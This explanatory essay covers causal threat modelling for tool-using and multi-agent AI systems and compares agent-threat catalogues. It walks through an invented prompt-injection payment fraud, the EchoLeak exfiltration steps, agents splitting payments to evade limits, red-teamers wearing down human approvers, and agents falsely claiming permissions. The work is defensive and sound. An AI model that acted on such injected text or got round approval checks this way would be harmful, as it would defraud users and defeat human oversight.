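# Causal threat models for AI agents that use tools and work with other agents

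## Agents, tools and what a causal threat model is

A causal threat model of an AI agent is a step-by-step account of how a harm involving that agent would come about. It sets out what has to happen first, what that makes possible, which conditions each step needs, and where a person or safeguard could stop the sequence. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this by combining event trees, which follow the consequences of a starting event, with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the paths that lead to it. Work on AI agents also commonly produces catalogues, which sort threats into categories such as "tool misuse" or "memory poisoning" without tracing how one event leads to another.

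### Agents, tool calls and multi-agent systems

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents are built on a large language model, with software that turns some of the model's text into actions. Each of these actions is a tool call, in which the agent uses other software to run code, query a database, send an email or make a payment. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, lists planning, memory and tool use as the elements that agents typically combine. Memory can carry an error from one session into the next.

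*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, calls existing definitions of an agent nebulous and uses working criteria instead. A system qualifies if it can do most of a task with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment (in practice, through write access to a computer), and handle vague instructions across different tasks. The index also notes that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can cause the harm directly. This removes a person who might have prevented the harm.

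Suppose a customer asks a travel-booking agent for a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under €900. The agent reads the customer's mail to find the dates, compares flights, pays with a stored card, and asks a hotel-booking company's agent to find a room. The two agents form a multi-agent system, which is a group of agents that exchange messages, share resources or act on the same environment. They have different owners, and neither has access to the other's instructions. Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, for example when thousands of booking agents watch the same fares and buy at the same moment.

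### Hazards, events and failure chains

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, an event as a change in a particular set of circumstances, and a consequence as the outcome of an event for somebody's objectives. In the travel case, the agent's standing permission to charge the card is a hazard, a payment to a fraudster is an event, and the consequence is that the customer loses the money and arrives without a room. The permission harms nobody by itself, and the agent could not do its job without it. Chin makes the same point about AI models' capabilities, which he treats as hazards because people can use them for good or bad. The ordered steps from hazard to harm form a failure chain, which some papers call a "risk pathway". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines risk in the usual safety-engineering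 way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Other sources define "hazard" differently. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between controllers and what they control. Its glossary defines a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss under certain outside conditions, and gives "vulnerability" as the security field's equivalent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI hazard as an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. So one analyst might start the travel case from the card permission, another from the state "the agent can pay an account that nobody has verified", and a third from the arrival of a fraudulent email. An analyst who starts from the email may never ask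 whether the agent needed the card. The plain meaning, a potential source of harm, is the safest, provided the analyst says which source.

Whether a hazard causes harm also depends on the circumstances. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates system factors, which are choices in design and development, from contextual factors in the agent's surroundings. In its example, an agent doesn't sanitize its input well enough, and malicious text on web pages hijacks its goals. Developers can improve the sanitizing and operators can block the pages, but a threat model that records only one of these conditions will miss one of the fixes.

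### From a catalogue entry to a causal model

OWASP's entry for "Tool Misuse" describes attackers who use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse tools it has permission to use. It recommends verifying access to tools, limiting the rate of calls, monitoring patterns of use and keeping logs. But a company that runs the travel agent cannot learn from the entry at which point in an attack each defence acts, or whether two defences guard the same point and leave another open.

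Here is a causal model of the same matter, using an invented attack on the travel agent. The attack begins with prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction.

| Step | Condition that lets it happen | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A mail with hidden text reaches the customer's inbox. The text gives a "new account" for hotel deposits. | The agent reads mail from unknown senders. | Mail filter, or a list of senders the agent may read |
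| 2. The agent treats the hidden text as an instruction. | Nothing separates the customer's orders from text that the agent merely reads. | A reading component with no power to trigger payments |
| 3. The agent sends the account number to the hotel agent, which repeats it in a booking summary. | The hotel agent accepts bank details from other agents. | A check against the hotel's own records |
| 4. The booking agent takes the summary as confirmation and pays. | The card permits payments to new recipients without approval. | Approval by the customer, or a spending limit |
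| 5. The customer loses the deposit. | Nobody notices before the money has gone. | Bank alert, delayed transfer or refund |

A list of threats would be least likely to include row 3. The hotel agent only returned the account number it had received, so the exchange was not a second check on the number, though it looks like one.

The chain can also branch. At step 2, the hidden text might ask for the customer's passport scan instead of a deposit, which a spending limit would not prevent. At step 4, the agent might respond to a refused payment by splitting it into amounts under the limit. The chain can also begin without fraud. If a genuine hotel sends a muddled note about another guest's bill and the agent misreads it, the chain continues from step 3 as before. A filter for malicious mail would let the note through, but requiring the customer's approval could still stop the payment.

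A flat list of risks doesn't separate causes from effects. *AgentDoG* (2026) argues that existing taxonomies mix origins, behaviours and outcomes, and often treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as parallel categories, although injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is how that risk appears in the agent's behaviour. In the table, injection belongs to the first two steps and the unauthorised payment to the fourth.

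OWASP adds short scenarios to its definitions. In one, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent's memory records chartered flights as free, and unauthorised bookings then get past the payment check. The scenario describes most of a causal chain, but a defender would still want to know why the memory accepts prices from a customer and why the payment check relies on the memory instead of the airline's fare.

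Some steps come long before the harm and look innocent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on reviewers who examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden goals against its developer. The reviewers drew up their own risk pathways to test whether the developer's threat model was complete. They distinguished pathways that end in harm from "precursor" pathways, which weaken the defences against it. A customer who approves forty harmless bookings and then switches approval off has completed a precursor pathway. No money goes missing that day, but step 4 no longer has its main barrier.

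The direction of the search also affects what an analyst finds. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends both forward chaining, from a source of risk to the harms it could produce, and backward chaining, from a harm to whatever could have enabled it. An analyst who works forward from the card permission arrives at fraud. Working backward from "the customer has no room" also leads to a cause unrelated to payments, a hotel agent that went offline halfway through a booking.

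### Why many agent failures have no attacker

In computer security, a threat model normally includes an adversary. OWASP describes threat modelling as the analysis of a system "from an adversarial perspective", organised around four standard questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. None of these questions mentions an attacker, but security analysts assume one by habit. The habit is useful because an analyst can ask at every step what an intelligent opponent would try next. This method doesn't work for accidents, which involve no opponent.

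Agents can fail by accident in many ways. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes an agent that can delete files and reads too much into an instruction, and a network of agents with conflicting objectives whose joint behaviour none of them intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which covers how to prevent severe harm from very capable AI, groups risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system itself in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

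Shah and colleagues leave both mistakes and structural risks out of their paper. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They consider structural risks hard for a developer to address because these often call for new norms or institutions. Leaving out both is defensible in a paper about harm to humanity at large, but it works less well for people who run agents today, because they also need to explain much smaller harms, such as a lost deposit or a deleted database.

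The catalogues are inconsistent about whether a threat requires an attacker. OWASP's summary table describes misaligned behaviour as something that can develop "without direct malicious input", but the longer description in the same guide opens with attackers who exploit prompt injection. The definition of "tool misuse" also varies. The entry quoted above requires an attacker. In OWASP's separate top-ten list for agentic applications, the category includes unsafe chaining of tools and ambiguous instructions, neither of which requires an attacker, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

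Writers therefore use competing terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words come from fields that define them differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk modelling" for the whole activity, which combines scenario building (the causal steps from hazard to harm) with risk estimation (how likely and how bad the harm is). It treats threat modelling as the sub-category that usually includes someone who means to cause harm. Chin avoids "threat" because it suggests an attacker, and is wary of "risk model" because it suggests numbers that he does not supply. He prefers "risk pathway modelling", a term from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. "Causal threat model"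 keeps the older security word but also covers failure chains without an attacker, such as the muddled hotel note.

### A claim from 2024, and four questions

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) also used "threat model" in the wider sense, covering both intended and unintended harm, in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the survey that set off much of this discussion. They wrote that many researchers had produced taxonomies of AI risks and harms, but that detailed threat models "have been relatively underexplored". As one remedy, they suggested standard risk-management methods such as causal mapping, in which analysts connect statements with arrows that mean "leads to". They hoped this would clarify whether and how harms might come about, and where policy could intervene.

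The claim that taxonomies are abundant but threat models are scarce needs testing. Reuel and colleagues make it in a single sentence, with ten references for the abundance of taxonomies and none for the scarcity of threat models. They were also writing about AI risks in general, so the shortage may be greater or smaller for agents. Chin presents his pathways as a response to them. Touzet and colleagues, writing at the end of 2025, found published scenarios helpful but narrow. Most dealt with one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and they usually did not cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. But Chin and Touzet and colleagues each offer a remedy for the shortage they describe, so they have a stake in the claim. There is also some evidence against it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) agrees that most taxonomies of agent threats follow the architecture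 of single agents, but it also lists a smaller body of work on interacting agents. This includes "Agentology", a graphical language for modelling the risks of AI systems that interact in settings such as smart electricity grids.

A diagram with arrows can still be only a catalogue of threats, so counting papers would not settle the matter. Four questions help to distinguish a causal threat model from a catalogue.

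1. Does the model trace the whole chain? Many analyses stop at what an AI system is able to do. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot stand in for its result, which has to come in units of harm and likelihood.

2. Does it cover several agents? Row 3 of the table exists only because the model includes the hotel agent. Chin notes that in some multi-agent cases nobody can trace the cause of the harm back to a single agent, and a model of one agent will miss these however detailed it is.

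3. Can it represent feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause? Suppose an airline's website slows down, booking agents time out and try again, and the extra requests slow the site further. OWASP describes a loop of another kind, in which an agent's false statement gains strength as memory and other agents repeat it. Chin draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents": in complex and tightly coupled systems, minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw and end in catastrophe, even when each part appears to work as intended. Some formal methods exclude loops by construction. A Bayesian network, which gives each variable a probability that depends on its direct causes, is one of them.

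4. What evidence supports each link? It may be a real incident, an experiment, the judgement of experts, or an assumption, and on the page all four look like the same arrow. The evidence also has to cover how the links depend on one another, which Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts at quantification tend to overlook. If two safeguards each fail half the time, both fail together a quarter of the time, but only if the failures are independent. A customer who approves payments unread is probably also a customer who ignores alerts from the bank.

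## What the catalogues of agent threats contain

There are now enough catalogues of agent threats for researchers to compare them. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) listed 193 threats and scored 16 published frameworks on how much guidance each offers against every threat. The three authors belong to Crew Scaler, a small US research organisation, and wrote the paper in reply to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. Their comparison helps show what it means for a catalogue to "cover" a threat.

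### 193 threats and 16 frameworks

The authors first wrote a technical description of how companies build agent systems, which runs to 86 chapters and thousands of pages. They then had a generative AI model reason like an attacker about each component in it and explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. After a professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI reviewed them, those that were redundant, wrong or off-topic were removed or revised. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories. In a disclaimer, the authors describe the items as plausible attacks that do not necessarily match confirmed weaknesses in any product.

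Many of the items combine several threats. "Approval Workflow and User Attention Vulnerabilities", for example, covers reviewers who approve requests unread because there are too many, malicious scripts that turn a keystroke into an approval, and requests that go through automatically when nobody answers in time. Sending reviewers fewer requests would help with the first problem but not the other two.

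A framework scores 1 on an item for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. Its coverage is the share of items on which it scores at least 2. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, the family of guides that includes OWASP's taxonomy of agent threats, had the highest coverage at 65.3%, and scored 3 on 14.5% of the items. A US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI (CDAO GenAI) and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework by two authors at Amazon Web Services, tied for second at 62.2%. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines came last at 6.2%. Across all 16 frameworks, the categories with the lowest average scores were non-determinism (1.231), where an agent can act differently on the same input, and data leakage (1.340). Memory poisoning had the highest average score, 1.578. Some of the gaps are by design, since the 16 include ethics guidelines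 and data-handling advice that were not written for agents.

According to the paper's abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category. This claim contradicts the results, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category.

The authors also rank the frameworks by "maturity", a composite that gives 60% of the weight to the average score (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and 40% to coverage. Let *c* be the share of items on which a framework scores at least 2, and *s* the share on which it scores 3. The average score is then 1 + *c* + *s*, which rescales to (*c* + *s*)/2, and the composite works out as:

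0.6 × (*c* + *s*)/2 + 0.4 × *c* = 0.7*c* + 0.3*s*

For OWASP this gives 0.7 × 0.653 + 0.3 × 0.145, or about 0.50, which matches the published figure. An item therefore receives 70% of the available credit for indirect guidance, and a direct, specific defence adds the remaining 30%. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems, offers a direct defence on 9.8% of the items, about twice the share of the Defense Department toolkit and three times that of ATFAA-SHIELD. But it ranks below both because they offer at least indirect guidance on more items.

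The result also depends on how finely each category is divided. Injection has 7 items, while non-determinism and data leakage have 34 each. A framework that solved prompt injection completely would gain at most 7 of the 193 items, or 3.6%, even though many known attacks on agents start with injected instructions.

Most importantly, coverage scores add up guidance across items, but one reliable break is enough to stop a failure chain. In the travel-booking fraud described earlier, a rule that the customer must approve every new payee could stop the payment on its own, even if the guidance on the other steps were poor. A framework that offers some guidance on two-thirds of the items could still leave certain chains with no break. The scores measure what a document contains, not whether the advice works, how likely a threat is or how much damage it would do.

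Non-determinism is a strange thing to count as a threat, because in a causal model it would appear as a condition on other steps. For example, a filter that caught a hidden instruction in testing may miss it on the next run. Five of the 193 items score 1 in every framework, and two of these concern randomness in specialised planning methods. A third is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all heading for which it is hard to imagine any framework providing a specific defence.

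### How the main catalogues sort threats

OWASP has published guides on agent security since February 2025, including a taxonomy of threats, advice for developers and, in December 2025, a list of ten leading risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a response to real incidents. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.

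One attack can involve several of the ten threats. The list gives EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of a hijacked goal. In Nguyen and colleagues' summary, a single crafted email could get past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, avoid the link filter by using a different link format, exploit images that load automatically, and send data out through a Microsoft Teams proxy domain. The user didn't have to click on anything. "Goal hijack" describes the start of this attack, but some of the easiest steps to block come later, such as the automatic loading of images.

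The announcement gives a named incident for six of the ten risks. The other four include cascading failures and insecure messages between agents, the two risks that most clearly require several agents. Nguyen and colleagues' table of the same ten risks adds an example for insecure messages, a technique called "agent session smuggling", but has none for cascading failures.

MAESTRO, another widely used scheme, divides an agent system into layers, from the underlying model up to the ecosystem where agents interact, and analysts look for threats in each layer. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE, an older security checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO but doesn't follow it in its own taxonomy, partly because a full methodology can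 put newcomers off. Layers help a team decide who should look at a problem, but they are less useful for tracing a failure that starts with a document, passes through an agent's memory and ends in a payment system.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to systems of several agents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed 17 further classes of threat. They judged that the guide omitted ten of these and partly covered the other seven. Several of the proposed classes need no attacker. In the "telephone game", a task changes slightly each time one agent delegates it to another, until the last agent's action no longer matches the original task. In another class, a safeguard causes the failure. A firewall removes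 an important detail while cleaning up a query, and the database then returns wrong or sensitive data. Analysts will miss this class if they treat safeguards only as places where a chain can stop.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It was largely a forecast based on interviews and threat modelling. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven failure modes after a year of tests on deployed agents. The new failure modes include supply chains that deliver malicious instructions instead of malicious code, visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen, and information planted early in a session that biases later decisions.

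The test results are more informative than the new categories. Red-teamers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. They wore reviewers down with requests, or split an action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Several attacks led from an outside input to a serious outcome, such as data theft, with no human involvement after the agent had started. But Microsoft reports these results as "high" or "very high" frequency and doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't convert them into probabilities.

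The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in 2025. The report instead sorts failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others. The report also lists seven risk factors, including information that only some agents have, network effects, and destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. Separating failures from the factors behind them brings the report closer to a causal model than a plain list of threats, but readers still have to work out which factor would produce which failure in a given system, and through what steps.

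### One entry: trust escalation between agents

One of Microsoft's seven additions is "Inter-Agent Trust Escalation". A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the orchestrator (an agent that assigns tasks to others) doesn't check the claim. Microsoft compares this to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks certain privileges tricks a program into using its own. An attacker can trick an agent this way with ordinary language alone.

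Suppose a company has one agent that reads invoices, another that makes payments, and an orchestrator between them. The invoice agent tells the orchestrator that the finance director has authorised it to release payments. To act on Microsoft's entry, the company's security team would still need to know:

- **How the invoice agent was compromised.** The entry begins after this has happened. Hidden text in a supplier's invoice and a malicious plug-in update require different defences.
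- **Which false claim the orchestrator accepts.** Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of identity, which would expose an impostor. But the invoice agent can prove who it is and still lie about its permissions. Microsoft also advises orchestrators not to trust roles that agents assert for themselves, which means that the company needs a separate record of permissions that agents can't edit.
- **What the orchestrator is able to grant.** If it has no power over payments, the lie achieves nothing.
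- **Whether the payment agent checks the request again.** It may not. In an experiment that Nguyen and colleagues cite, attacks that exploited trust between agents succeeded 82.4% of the time, against 41.2% for direct prompt injection.
- **How long the extra permission lasts.** It might cover one invoice, or remain in place until somebody removes it.
- **Who would notice, and how soon.** A log of unusual permission claims is of little use if payments clear in seconds and nobody reads the log until Monday.

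The same harm can happen without any agent lying. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a verifier agent that should only check other agents' work but starts carrying out tasks because it has inherited their permissions by mistake. Proof of identity would not help, since every agent is what it says it is.

Microsoft leaves these questions to its readers, telling them to ask whether each category can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. This is partly reasonable, because only the company running a system knows what its orchestrator can grant. But many companies build on the same frameworks and protocols, so some of the conditions will recur, and a published model could describe those once.

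### Causal content in the catalogues

Catalogues give people a shared vocabulary and help testers cover threats they might otherwise miss. A causal model of a single chain can do neither, however detailed it is. Two companies comparing incidents can use a catalogue to check whether they mean the same thing by "memory poisoning". Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's, and that Nvidia's safety framework for agents draws heavily on OWASP's threat-modelling guide. A tester who works only from past incidents might never try hiding instructions in an image, but Microsoft tells red teams to treat all seven new categories as mandatory.

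Some entries also contain detailed causal information. Nguyen and colleagues' item on approval requests that time out is close to a complete failure chain. An attacker learns that the system automatically approves requests left unanswered for two hours and submits a dangerous one on a Friday. The action goes ahead before anyone returns on Monday. The item includes the condition (silence counts as approval) and the fix (silence should count as refusal). Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt note that one of their classes, in which agents pass on confident errors, could trigger two of the others. According to SC Media, OWASP's entry on cascading failures describes how an initial defect grows into system-wide damage and lists symptoms that operators could observe.

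Microsoft's taxonomy lists its categories side by side, but its test results show that one can lead to another. Testers often began by getting an agent to reveal how it worked, sometimes just by asking, and many of the most damaging attacks depended on what they learned. They also used injected instructions to plant false memories, which the agent carried into later sessions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier taxonomies, includes a "causal taxonomy". This taxonomy records who or what causes each risk (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Researchers can use these labels to count which kinds of cause the literature concentrates on. The labels are much less useful for tracing a particular harm, because they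 describe attributes of a cause and don't link one event to the next. An agent that misreads a hotel's note and pays the wrong bill has the same labels as an agent that deletes a company's database by mistake (AI, unintentional, after deployment), although the two cases have almost no safeguards in common. The travel-booking fraud is harder to label, because a human deliberately starts it and an AI system unintentionally completes it.

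Newer schemes combine several dimensions. *AgentDoG* records three stages of a causal chain, namely where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. It can distinguish the misread note from the injected instruction, even if both lead to the same lost deposit. It omits the conditions that let one stage lead to the next, which are what a defender can change.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes 32 families of threat using four dimensions: the part of the system affected, the boundary the threat crosses (between an agent and a tool, for instance), the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. These dimensions can distinguish attacks that look alike, such as two that both cross the boundary between agents, where one changes what an agent does and the other extracts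 private data. According to the paper, the scheme does not encode the order of events or what caused what. The labels in a row of the table need not occur together in a single attack, so a row can't be read as a chain of failures.

### Which listed threats researchers have tested

Baek and colleagues also looked at how many of the listed threats are supported by experiments. Their September 2026 review covers 66 studies. They examined 22 in detail, all of which carry out at least one attack on an agent and publish some of their materials, such as code or prompts.

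Most of these 22 studies deal with prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety restrictions), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Human oversight, system-wide threats and compromises that last from one session to the next receive less attention. Sixteen of the studies test single agents and six test multi-agent systems. Ten of the 11 benchmarks reviewed cover only single agents. Seven studies test a defence, but only two of them test it in a multi-agent system.

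These figures describe a selected group of studies. The authors left out experiments with no public materials, and they warn that their results don't show a lack of research elsewhere. Still, the imbalance matters for modeling failures that involve several agents, because the links between agents have the least public evidence in this group.

The studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels: the model's response changes, the agent's plan or chosen action changes, or something outside the agent verifiably changes for the worse. The AgentDojo benchmark checks whether an agent in a simulated email or banking system carries out the attacker's task. A study of intercepted messages between agents counts altered answers to multiple-choice questions. Such altered answers are evidence that a tampered message can change an agent's reasoning,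 but they are little evidence of whether the agent would then move money, which is a separate causal step and needs its own test.

Results about one kind of harm don't carry over to another either. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable in the study of intercepted messages, but chains were generally among the safer arrangements in a study of leaks of private data. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different things, but neither study shows whether chains are safe in general.

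Time is another weak point, because an attack that works immediately doesn't prove that the compromise will last. AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks, addresses this by planting a false memory in one phase and testing in a later one whether the agent retrieves it and acts on it. This gives separate evidence for two steps that a catalogue would list together as memory poisoning.

The gap in research on human oversight is the most awkward one for companies that run agents now. Microsoft's testers found that bypassing human approval was the failure they could exploit most consistently, yet oversight is one of the areas the 22 studies cover less. A company that relies on an employee to approve its agents' payments has little public data on how often a tired reviewer would let a bad one through, and may have to test its own staff to find out.

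## Causal mapping: a Norwegian cyberattack scenario and six catastrophic AI risks

Causal mapping, the method that Reuel and colleagues suggested, starts from people's beliefs about what leads to what. A company can therefore use it with its staff even if it has no test data on its reviewers. They connect their beliefs with arrows, then search the diagram for patterns that none of them had pointed out, including feedback loops, which a Bayesian network can't contain.

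### How people build and read a causal map

Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann, who work on methods for helping organisations make decisions, developed this form of causal mapping with colleagues. They started from George Kelly's 1955 psychological theory that people make sense of the world through contrasts, which he called constructs. One person may use "respect" as the opposite of contempt and another as the opposite of disobedience, so the two will expect different things from a respectful employee. Eden, Smithin and Wiltshire (1980), in *Cognition Simulation and Learning*, turned Kelly's idea into diagrams that a computer could search. One map of a local government housing officer's views included her belief that floating a policy informally, rather than using only formal reports, would make council members more favourable to it.

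Ackermann, Eden and Cropper, in *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, advise mappers to break an account into phrases of no more than about 10 to 12 words, keep the speaker's own language, and put goals at the top and the options that might achieve them below. An arrow means "may lead to" or "may imply" and gives no probability. A minus sign on an arrow means that more of the cause leads to less of the effect.

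A cognitive map shows one person's views. Mappers can combine several cognitive maps into a causal map, or a group can build a causal map together in a workshop. In *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, Pyrko and Dörfler merge two people's statements only if the statements around them are also related, because the same words can mean different things. Eden, Smithin and Wiltshire had seen this problem at a national charity, where some policy disagreements arose because officers understood the phrase "awareness of charity" differently. Pyrko and Dörfler also delete an arrow from A to C if it stands for the same argument as the arrows from A to B and from B to C.

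Once the map is complete, analysts look for busy statements, which have many arrows in and out, for end points, which have arrows coming in but none going out, and for loops. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces itself, while one with an odd number is balancing, meaning that it counteracts a change. Pyrko and Dörfler found a reinforcing loop in a map of 1,869 statements, far too many to search by eye. The map came from their study of groups of health workers in Scotland who were supposed to learn from one another through a dedicated website. The members emailed each other instead, which disappointed the course leaders who ran the site. The members then had to explain their absence to a government representative, trusted the site less, stopped discussing real problems there and relied even more on email.

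Managers of large projects usually keep a risk register, which lists the likelihood and impact of each risk separately. Ackermann, Eden and colleagues, in *Systemic risk assessment*, object that a register does not show how one risk can make another worse. They developed their alternative with a multinational company after analysing several projects that had run far over budget. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues (2014), in *Systemic risk elicitation*, describe a similar process for projects with many parties and "interlocking uncertainties", in which a wide range of stakeholders build a causal map together. Like a risk register, a catalogue of agent threats does little to show how one risk can make another worse.

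### The Norwegian telecoms scenario

The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection publishes detailed scenarios of national crises. One describes a cyberattack on the central nodes of the network run by Telenor, a telecoms company whose infrastructure also carries traffic for broadcasters, other phone operators and the emergency services. The attack cuts off all electronic communication in Norway for five days. The directorate estimated that this would lead to about 50 additional deaths, make another 200 to 300 people significantly more ill, and cause direct losses of 2 to 10 billion kroner.

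In *Accounting for systemic risk in analysis of crisis scenarios*, Gonzalez, Abbas and Paulsen (2024) chose this scenario because it was detailed and crossed several sectors, so they expected it to contain many connected risks. They divided the text into 43 numbered statements and entered them in Strategyfinder, a program that grew out of Eden and Ackermann's work. A few statements describe conditions rather than risks. One is that Telenor's network is "robust and well protected", and the arrow from it to the network's failure has a minus sign.

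In the main chain, a successful attack causes Telenor's network to fail, which also brings down Broadnet, a network that shares some of the same infrastructure. The other operators rely mainly on these two, so no alternative is left, and radio, television and the internet stop working. Leaders can't coordinate, and patients wait longer for treatment. Several chains end at a statement about public anxiety, fear and powerlessness, which has incoming arrows but no outgoing ones.

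Strategyfinder found no loops in this map. Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that the official scenario was incomplete, because an attack on this scale must be expected to escalate. Paulsen, a co-author and the crisis manager of the municipality of Kristiansand, then added arrows between statements already on the map. The paper says he added five but lists six. The last column of this table shows how many loops use each arrow.

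| Added arrow | Reason | Loops that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency lines and networks hampered → people can't call an ambulance normally | Calls depend on the hampered networks | 4 |
| People can't call an ambulance normally → emergency lines and networks hampered | The difficulty adds to the disruption of rescue work | 1 |
| Public anxiety → emergency lines and networks hampered | More people seek rescue, often by sending messengers to rescuers who are already under pressure | 5 |
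| People can't call an ambulance normally → slower treatment | Patients reach care late | 2 |
| Emergency lines and networks hampered → the public lacks important information | Rescue services may detect dangers that call for a public alert | 2 |
| More people seriously ill → slower treatment | Hospitals have more work | 1 |

All seven loops in the revised map were reinforcing. In one, people can't call an ambulance, so the public becomes more anxious and sends messengers to the rescue services, which then work even less well. In another, slower treatment leads hospitals to cancel planned operations, more patients become seriously ill, and treatment slows further.

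Gonzalez and colleagues next counted how many loops each statement belonged to and called this number its "potency". (Pyrko and Dörfler use "potent" differently, for a starting point that leads to many outcomes.) The statement about hampered emergency lines was in six of the seven loops, public anxiety in five, and the inability to call an ambulance in four. The reasoning is that a measure against a statement weakens every loop that passes through it, so keeping the emergency lines working would interrupt six loops at once. Planners would need a separate measure for the seventh, the hospital loop, such as protecting planned operations from cancellation.

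The method also works on a larger scale, within limits. For *Elicitation, analysis and mitigation of systemic pandemic risks* (2021), Gonzalez, Eden and colleagues held six online workshops on Covid-19 with experts from the health service and other sectors in southern Norway. The participants first entered risks without seeing anyone else's, then saw the whole set and drew arrows between them. Between workshops, analysts looked for the risks that lay in the most loops and the arrows whose removal would eliminate the most loops. The participants proposed measures, and the analysts repeated the count as if those measures had worked. The map contained about 180 risks and more than four million loops. A total this large is of little use for understanding the pandemic, because each extra arrow in a dense map can create a great many loops.

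### Weaknesses of counting loops

Five of the seven Norwegian loops depend on a single arrow from public anxiety to hampered emergency lines. Public anxiety was an end point in the original map, and adding this arrow turned five of the chains that ended there into loops. Without it, no statement would lie in more than one loop. The potency scores therefore depend largely on one crisis manager's judgement that frightened people would hamper the rescue services. He may well be right, but the paper's only evidence for the arrow is a one-sentence rationale.

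The results also depend on how the statements are worded. "Emergency lines hampered" and "people can't call an ambulance normally" state nearly the same fact, yet the map has arrows between them in both directions, so the pair counts as a loop. If the two were merged, six loops would remain, and the merged statement and public anxiety would each be in five of them, leaving a planner without a clear first choice. Ackermann, Eden and Cropper admit that "there is no definitive map of an account". The mapper's skill also matters. In Pyrko and Dörfler's study, the mapper recorded about 35 statements per hour of interview at first and 70 to 100 after more practice.

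Loops also differ in strength, which a count ignores. Suppose that a shock of size 1 hits a statement, and that a fraction *g* of it comes back each time the effect goes round the loop. If *g* is less than 1, the total effect is:

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

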